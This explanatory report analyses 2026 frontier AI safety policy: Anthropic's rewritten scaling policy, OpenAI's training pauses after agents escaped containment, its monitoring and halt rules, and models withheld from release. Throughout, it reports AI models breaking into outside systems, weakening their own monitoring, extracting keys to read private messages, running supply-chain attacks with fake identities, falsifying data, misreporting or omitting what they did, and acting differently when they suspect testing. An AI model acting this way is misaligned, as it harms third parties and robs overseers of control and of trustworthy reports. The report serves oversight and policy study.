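In exchange, the new policy requires much more disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a safety official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to go ahead. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals would create anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable.

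A non-binding goal can still get results. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It was only moderately confident of doing so by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with several months of outside submissions. Anthropic assessed its own work, but it had described the test in advance.

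The sharpest criticism concerned what people had believed about Anthropic's earlier promise. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, and that the company was responsible for this impression. One reader commented on the post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

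Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. But he thought abandoning them openly was more honest than changing the rules just before a release. In a second post, he called the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

Karnofsky is right about the small print, but a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. If the company can revise the promise at that point, outsiders are relying on its goodwill, just as they would be without a promise. Anthropic also dropped its promise early. By its own account, it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead. It could have kept the promise until then, although dropping it in the middle of a crisis would have looked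 much worse.

Anthropic has since made four smaller revisions. Among other changes, they let the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and state explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, was still current in mid-November.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

A difficult case soon arose under the new policy. A company crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly helps to double the rate of AI progress and the acceleration looks likely to continue. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better methods together would normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would produce a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

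On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a document for its public share sale that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had not observed a doubling in its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

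METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had seen the unpublished version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from its figures, just short of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. With figures this close, rounding would determine whether a rule that forced a company to stop at exactly 2 took effect.

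The 2025 policy combined a similar threshold with a commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.4, if the threshold is crossed, Anthropic is instead to keep records of all critical development work, use AI to search them for signs of trouble, attempt ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and report publicly on its progress. If it has to redact a Risk Report heavily, an outside reviewer must see the full version. None of these tasks requires Anthropic to stop training, and the company told investors that it was still working out what meeting the threshold implied.

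Amodei made a broader promise when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, pledging to pace training and deployment and take "as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). This is close to the 2023 promise, but it sets no threshold, and the written policy leaves the decision largely to him. He has since acted on it to some extent by delaying the company's next big training run, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported.

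### Promises that depend on rivals

Other companies had made their safety rules depend on competitors before Anthropic did. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause predates the overhaul of the framework that OpenAI began in the summer of 2026.

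Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had included looser language since February 2025. It recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and said that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not set conditions like OpenAI's for when the company might decide not to adopt them.

The main argument for such clauses is that a pause by one company alone could make the world less safe. Anthropic argues that if one company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

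Whether this is right depends on how careless the rival is and how likely it is to take the lead. Suppose a company has a model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pause would cut this to 1%. During the pause, a rival might take the lead with a model that carries a 10% chance. If only the leader's model matters and the rival overtakes with probability *q*, the risk after a pause is:

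1% × (1 − *q*) + 10% × *q* = 1% + 9% × *q*

Pausing is safer as long as *q* is below about 44%. If the rival's model carries a 20% risk, the limit falls to 21%. If it carries only a 6% risk, the limit rises to 80%. These figures are invented, but they show that a company can't justify going ahead just by pointing to a less careful competitor. It also needs good reason to think that the competitor would overtake it and would be a much more dangerous leader than the company itself.

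The argument is weaker still for biological weapons, because an attacker can use any sufficiently capable model that lacks proper safeguards, not just the leading one. A second such model gives attackers another option even if a careless rival has already released the first. Removing the filters would do less additional harm if every attacker could already use the rival's model, but some people will have access to only one of the two models, or will be better at getting around one company's protections.

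The two-firm game offers a better argument for conditional promises. If one firm promises to test whatever happens, its rival earns 95 by rushing and only 70 by testing. If the firm promises to test only while its rival does, a rival that rushes will soon face another rushing firm and earn 65, less than the 70 it would earn by testing. A conditional promise can therefore give the rival a reason to be careful too, whereas an unconditional one protects the public only from the company that makes it. But this works only if the rival believes the threat and each firm can see what the other is doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation in its policy applies.

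It also works much less well with many companies, because one careless developer can release all the others from their promises. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index scored D− or F, so a company could easily find a careless rival, although not every low-scoring company has a model dangerous enough to trigger OpenAI's clause.

The requirement to stay more protective than a rival does little if the rival's safeguards are weak enough. If the rival's filters stop 60% of attempts to get help with a weapon, a company whose filters stop 99% could weaken them until they stop only 61% and still meet the requirement. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition, and it would be deciding while a less cautious competitor was taking its customers.

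A clause would avoid much of this problem if it let a company relax its commitments only after an independent body had confirmed the rival's conduct. Anthropic would prefer to go further and have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

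The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the 12.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance, probably because companies can adopt governance practices from older industries without solving any scientific problem, but most haven't. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

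No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. An engineer might design a plant so that a serious accident is expected less than once in 10,000 years. AI companies tend to promise to avoid "severe" risks or keep risks "acceptable", and nobody can measure whether they have kept those promises. Most also scored close to zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already listed, and offered research plans instead of working safeguards against losing control of a model.

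The frameworks were also often vague about stopping. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not clearly state who could veto a decision to go ahead. Several companies measured their risks against those of competitors, a practice the researchers warn could weaken standards across the industry over time.

These scores reflect what companies wrote, and a company can behave better or worse than its framework. The researchers mainly checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and some of the scoring was subjective. They finished before Anthropic's rewrite, so the policy that scored highest still ruled out training or deploying a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Version 3 would probably lose marks for dropping that commitment and gain some for its Risk Reports and outside reviews.

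## OpenAI's training pauses after the Hugging Face breach

Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models with "Critical" capability, whether or not the company planned to release them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied the company's risk assessment to released models, but to internal deployment only "in some cases".

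The OpenAI models that left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not rated Critical, so the company's strictest rule for unreleased models didn't apply. They were also running without their usual protections because OpenAI had expected the test environment to contain them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from later tests that the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented the breach, which would mean the models were more dangerous inside OpenAI than they would have been in customers' hands.

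OpenAI had already had a milder version of this problem. In July it described an unreleased model that had taken unauthorised actions while staff were using it. The company paused access, added monitoring, and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be minor. In one of the minor cases, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' workspaces for no good reason. OpenAI concluded that tests before deployment are essential but that deployment "reveals behaviors they miss", IT Brief New Zealand reported.

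### The first pause

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the affected jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

Separately, OpenAI disclosed on 7 August that after several days of tests it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It didn't confirm the rating until 1 September, so it had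 acted on preliminary evidence, which is how a threshold should work when tests are uncertain.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It described the pause in the past tense, so the public probably learned of it only after it ended. The largest reinforcement learning run the company had planned was still on hold while staff gathered more evidence from smaller runs.

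The pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of AI development over safety, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Product work and other research continued. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said affected researchers could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

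OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs a few days later. By then it had also created a test based on the breach, which gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI already knew to look for this kind of misbehaviour.

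### The September incident and the second pause

On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions that should have kept it off the live internet and sent questions to a public chatbot to get help with a search task. The times below come from OpenAI's account, as reported by TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The deadline in the third row instead follows from a rule OpenAI had published in August.

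| Approximate time after the agent got out | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The monitoring system raises an alert |
| 18 minutes | A human reviewer acknowledges it |
| 45 minutes | Staff should have paused the run by now if this was a top-priority alert that they could not dismiss |
| 2 hours 50 minutes | Somebody stops the run by hand |

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying that when the run didn't stop, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff may have taken the missing shutdown as a sign that the alert was not serious. That would be an easy mistake, but a dangerous one, because the automatic shutdown may fail in the cases where people most need to step in.

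OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. This pause was much broader than the one in August, which covered one kind of training on some models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives its length as 11 days, from the incident to the restart on 1 October. In its first account, OpenAI said it began the wider pause some time after stopping the single run, so much of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

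OpenAI also abandoned the model involved and will start a new training run with more alignment work, even though the original training had correctly penalised the agent for getting around the restrictions. Such penalties make a behaviour less likely over time, but they can't undo what the model has already done.

When OpenAI looked further, it found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in a similar way. Its monitoring had underrated the severity of some of them, Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reported. OpenAI also found that it had made a basic error in reading some alerts, by treating an agent's failure to get the information it was after as evidence that the agent had never got out, even though it had contacted an outside service.

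Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack its research environment. They found no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors detecting them, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). They did find previously unknown security flaws. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that almost every service OpenAI had left connected after the July breach had weaknesses that gave the agents limited internet access. OpenAI had spent much of August strengthening the same environment and had evidently missed many of its weaknesses.

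### What the new rules require of staff

OpenAI published its new rules for unreleased models one at a time between August and November.

| Rule | Published in 2026 | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pause when in doubt | 18 August | Pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false |
| Safety case | 28 September, extended by November | Get approval for a written safety argument before starting research in which models act as agents |
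| No live internet in training | 23 October | Train the most capable models on stored copies of web pages |
| Central halt | 9 November | Order a stop, after which the model's output ends within 35 seconds |
| Stage review | 18 November | Pass a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release |

The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI notifies its safety, security and research teams together, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish that the alert is a false alarm. This gives people well below the chief executive the authority to interrupt an expensive training run. However, OpenAI only aims to issue the alert itself within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up a concern. A run could therefore continue for about an hour without anyone breaking the rules, which is a long time for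 an agent that works much faster than a person.

OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need a safety case, or structured safety documentation, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express noted that the guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, including evaluations as well as training.

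The September incident shows why a safety case has to cover the people who respond to alerts. OpenAI's safety case for that run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet and monitoring detected it, but detection did little good while nobody stopped the run.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of escaping during a run, monitoring detects 90% of escapes, and staff stop the run in time in 80% of the cases it detects. The chance of an escape that nobody stops in time is:

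1% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28%

If staff always acted in time, the risk would be 0.1%. In this invented example, hesitation nearly triples the risk even though the model, containment and monitoring stay the same. The real risk could be higher, because the calculation treats each failure as independent, and a model that can find a gap in its containment may also be better at avoiding detection.

A safety case is also weak if no one has tried hard to disprove it. OpenAI now considers the results of large-scale attacks by its own agents when deciding whether training can go ahead. Such attacks would have been useful before September, when an untested assumption about internet access turned out to be false.

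The ban on live internet access makes research somewhat less realistic, since a stored copy of the web does not change or respond as real websites do. OpenAI thinks training and most evaluation can work without the live internet. It plans to keep the ban until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it did not explain what those improvements would be, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI will therefore decide for itself when the safeguards are good enough.

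Once a model is deployed internally, staff can give it much wider access, including to the internet and the company's Slack messages and code. The review before internal deployment is probably the most important of the new checks, because a mistake there exposes OpenAI's own systems and possibly other people's. Under the older rules, the main decision came just before release, when employees might already have been using the model for weeks.

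OpenAI has been less clear about who can block a model at these reviews. It wrote that its Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise the company's leaders, "may" review the decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Researchers now need approval to start an experiment, but OpenAI has not given anyone outside its leadership a clear veto over moving a model to the next stage.

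OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt that addresses the failed shutdown in September. Either a person or the monitoring system can order a stop, which no longer depends on the researchers' own software to carry it out. If the halt system breaks down, models in the research environment stop producing output. But the 35 seconds begin only when the stop is ordered. In September, about two and a half hours passed between a person acknowledging the alert and the run ending, so a faster switch would have saved little time unless staff had also used it sooner.

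### What the pauses cost

OpenAI did not publish the total cost of its August security work or the total delay it caused. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the July breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is small compared with the cost of developing a leading model, but it excludes engineers' time and the cost of the pauses. Monitoring and the continuous attacks on the research environment are now permanent expenses.

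The delays probably hurt more. Work covered by both pauses stopped for about 25 days in total. A complete stop of that length would use up more than a quarter of a company's lead if its closest rival were three months behind. OpenAI never stopped completely, and in August it moved most of the chips freed from Astra-class work to its other models, so it lost less than that. The company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

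OpenAI's main competitors did not announce matching pauses in August. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said at the time it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI therefore accepted a delay alone, which a company would avoid if the simple race argument were right.

One likely reason is that OpenAI had more to lose from an accident during training than from many kinds of misuse by customers. The July breach compromised some of its own systems as well as Hugging Face's and led to a Senate investigation. A model that can break into well-protected computers threatens its developer first, so the developer has a stronger incentive to contain it than to prevent harm that falls entirely on strangers. Glaese told reporters that OpenAI was committed to higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development", as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue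 Agent Hacking Incidents*.

### What outsiders can verify

The July breach is the best documented part of this episode. METR (2026) investigated it using data from OpenAI, and said the report was much stronger because the company was willing to share broader datasets. Hugging Face also had its own reasons to investigate.

Outsiders have found some incidents without OpenAI's help. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that researchers documented the company's agents misusing a German wiki, and that OpenAI then acknowledged it. The research group Transluce also reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this by late September. Outsiders could discover these incidents because the agents left traces on other people's computers, which an agent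 misbehaving entirely inside OpenAI would not do.

For those cases, the public depends on the company's own reports. On 16 September, OpenAI described six cases of behaviour such as inventing data and concealing mistakes, and promised to disclose incidents more systematically. It chose the cases individually, and Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that they don't indicate how often its models behave this way.

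Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would be as transparent as it could, but that the companies in which its agents had found vulnerabilities should decide whether to disclose them, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

That reason doesn't apply to basic figures on how the new rules work. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* found that OpenAI has not released independent test results for the central halt, or said how often it has used the halt and how many of those stops were false alarms. It would also help to know how many safety cases reviewers have rejected and how often staff miss the 30-minute limit.

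On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups that may soon make the company easier to check. The groups' first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the groups credible partners but argued that their access falls short of what Altman had pledged.

### Whether OpenAI acted too late

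Both pauses came after a model had already escaped, and critics thought OpenAI should have anticipated the July breach. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored closely, but only the work it considered riskiest. The breach showed that it had misjudged which work needed close monitoring.

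On 18 June, a month before OpenAI disclosed the breach, one of its agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI didn't discover this until 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. If someone had noticed the June incident within a day or two, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to tighten its test environments before July.

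*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal rules, makes the same complaint about the whole industry, that outside researchers usually get involved only after something has gone wrong. It recommends placing independent examiners inside companies, as regulators do at nuclear plants and large banks.

The criticism is less fair when applied to the August decisions. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of test results, and Astra had played no part in the breach. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On the same day, however, Glaese said that everything OpenAI was doing was meant to prevent a similar breach. Most plausibly, the tests would have forced some restrictions anyway, and the breach made them broader and faster.

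The September escape is harder to excuse because OpenAI had already paused training once, strengthened its containment and published a rule for handling alerts. A model still got out while staff were unsure whether to stop it. To its credit, the company halted its most important work over a fairly small escape. Waiting for a more harmful incident would have been less disruptive in the short run but a much worse policy.

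The second pause didn't fix every problem either. In the first week after training resumed, OpenAI's agents twice weakened the company's monitoring during routine work, and neither case triggered an automatic stop, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI’ın yapay zekaları kendi güvenlik denetimini devre dışı bıraktı*.

Other developers have had similar problems. After OpenAI disclosed the July breach, Anthropic said its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. TechSpot reported that three organisations were affected. Meta has disclosed comparable incidents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, and Engadget lists Google among the companies whose models have reportedly misbehaved. The British government says in the AI Security Institute's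 *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, especially now that those risks appear during development. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar hacking abilities soon, but its new rules apply only to OpenAI's models.

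## Claude Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra: models held back from release

Withholding a finished model means giving up sales that could begin the same week, whereas pausing a training run delays a model that isn't finished. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in April 2026 because it thought the model was too good at hacking to sell to everyone. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because the model went beyond its instructions and gave misleading accounts of its own work. Developers can often restrict a dangerous skill with filters and access rules, but bad conduct is harder to restrict because it occurs during ordinary, legitimate jobs.

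### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that maintain widely used software access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations got access.

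Partners were to use the model for defensive work. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy. Anthropic also promised to report on the project's findings within 90 days.

By Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bigger change was in turning flaws into working attacks. When Anthropic tested both models on a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

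The British government's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model had an average pass rate of 68.6% on the institute's expert-level tasks, compared with 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step break-in at a small, weakly defended company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

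OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon scored 71.4% on the same tasks and completed the break-in in 2 of 10 attempts. That is too few attempts to tell which model was better at hacking. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 that same month, with filters against misuse, so Anthropic's partners had only weeks before the public could use a comparable model.

Even a short head start has some value. A company that finds a flaw in its browser can protect hundreds of millions of people with one update. A few weeks make very little difference for hospital equipment or old routers, because their owners rarely update them.

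Anthropic later widened access by offering the same model in two versions, the filtered Claude Fable for everyone and the less restricted Mythos for vetted users. Fable was available by early September, since OpenAI's launch post from that time, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares OpenAI's new model with Fable 5 and 5.1.

Google followed in October with a restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon. Within about six months, all three leading American developers had limited who could use their most capable models, or at least those models' most dangerous functions.

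### GPT-6 Astra, the "Critical" model that OpenAI released

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming a Critical rating for the model's hacking ability. OpenAI could still release a model with that rating if the safeguards matched the danger.

Without its safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can do well on this kind of test if its training data described old flaws, so OpenAI built another version from flaws at most three months old. On that version, Astra scored 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

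OpenAI mainly restricted Astra's cybersecurity capabilities rather than withholding the model. Some cybersecurity customers got Astra on the first day, and most other paying customers got it over the next few days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that people on the free tier or the cheapest plan would not get it. The public version helps check and patch code but refuses more advanced tasks, such as writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI planned to open up these tasks to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak. Classifiers also monitor the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task that appears to go beyond what the user authorised.

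OpenAI also argued that Astra behaved much better than its predecessor. The table combines results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with one result from the AI Security Institute.

| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
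| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Drew a serious misconduct flag in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |
| Carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (AI Security Institute) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The replayed coding tasks are probably the most useful of OpenAI's own tests, because they come from real work by its staff. OpenAI left each conversation unchanged and had both models write the next turn using simulated tools. Astra's 34 flags amount to 0.063% of tasks. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to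 go live.

By contrast, the AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes ran supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people will install. The institute gave models a hard hacking exercise in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. Astra sometimes targeted open-source projects unrelated to the exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

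OpenAI's system card, published 25 days before the institute's post, reports a lower attack rate of 12% (60 of 499 runs) in what seems to be an earlier round of the same testing. When the testers stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs. Clear instructions therefore prevent most of the attacks, but many users won't think to forbid attacks on third parties.

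Astra often asked for permission, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as consent even after noting that no person had written the reply.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), the institute's technical report, concludes that Astra may attempt actions that cause harm in the real world. The test's main limitation, according to the institute, is that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated, and may have attacked only because it had worked out that nobody would get hurt. That is a fair defence of Astra, but a model's belief that it is in a test offers little protection. In earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated just before attacking them.

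Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's output expressed awareness of being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo therefore thought that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

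OpenAI released Astra knowing all this, apart from the institute's later figures, and knowing that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. It justified the release by arguing that Astra respected limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that filters and monitoring would catch many of the remaining violations.

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra failed

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch, and the company confirmed it the same day.

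Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done. According to Mint's summary of the Journal's report, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported which actions it had taken. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

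The model improved in one respect, which Jain called "model laziness", by giving up less readily when a task became difficult. This improvement may be closely related to the faults, because users want an assistant that persists but also knows when to stop, and it is hard to train a model to do both.

A simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose a grader gives a model 1 point for finishing a task, 0 for stopping at an obstacle and −4 for an unauthorised shortcut that the grader notices. If the grader notices a share *p* of the shortcuts, taking one earns on average:

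(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 1 − 5*p*

With a penalty of −4, training will favour shortcuts over stopping if the grader notices fewer than 20% of them. Raising the penalty to −9 lowers that limit to 10%. But graders also wrongly punish legitimate persistence. If this happens more than 20% of the time with a penalty of −4, or more than 10% with −9, the model learns to give up on honest approaches. Heavier penalties therefore make the model less likely to take shortcuts but more likely to give up on honest work, and only a more accurate grader reduces both problems.

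OpenAI has not published GPT-6.1 Astra's failure rates or the level it would have had to reach for release. The company normally publishes a system card when it releases a model, but it cancelled this one. The recent cards on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include one for GPT-6.1 Terra, a different model, but none for GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether it was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had sold to the public even though it did badly on many of the tests above.

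This is a pity, because the results for a model that failed would be at least as useful to other developers as those for one that passed. They would also be of little use to an attacker, since no customer has the model.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra came to be released

There is no public evidence that anyone outside OpenAI received GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, the company planned to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning for use in later GPT-6 models. GPT-6.2 Astra may be the product of that training.

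OpenAI released the new model on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. Training of the company's most capable models was on hold until 1 October, so OpenAI had less than seven weeks for any further training and testing.

The new model has not clearly fixed the problems that led to its predecessor's cancellation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when describing its work. A model that doesn't mention that it couldn't run half the tests, for example, is misleading its user about what it has done, which was one of Jain's two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

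| Model | OpenAI's decision | Staying within scope | Reporting its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Released 3 September | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests, worse in the AI Security Institute's | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled 28 September | Worse than GPT-6 Astra, no figures published | Worse than GPT-6 Astra, no figures published |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released 17 November | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles |

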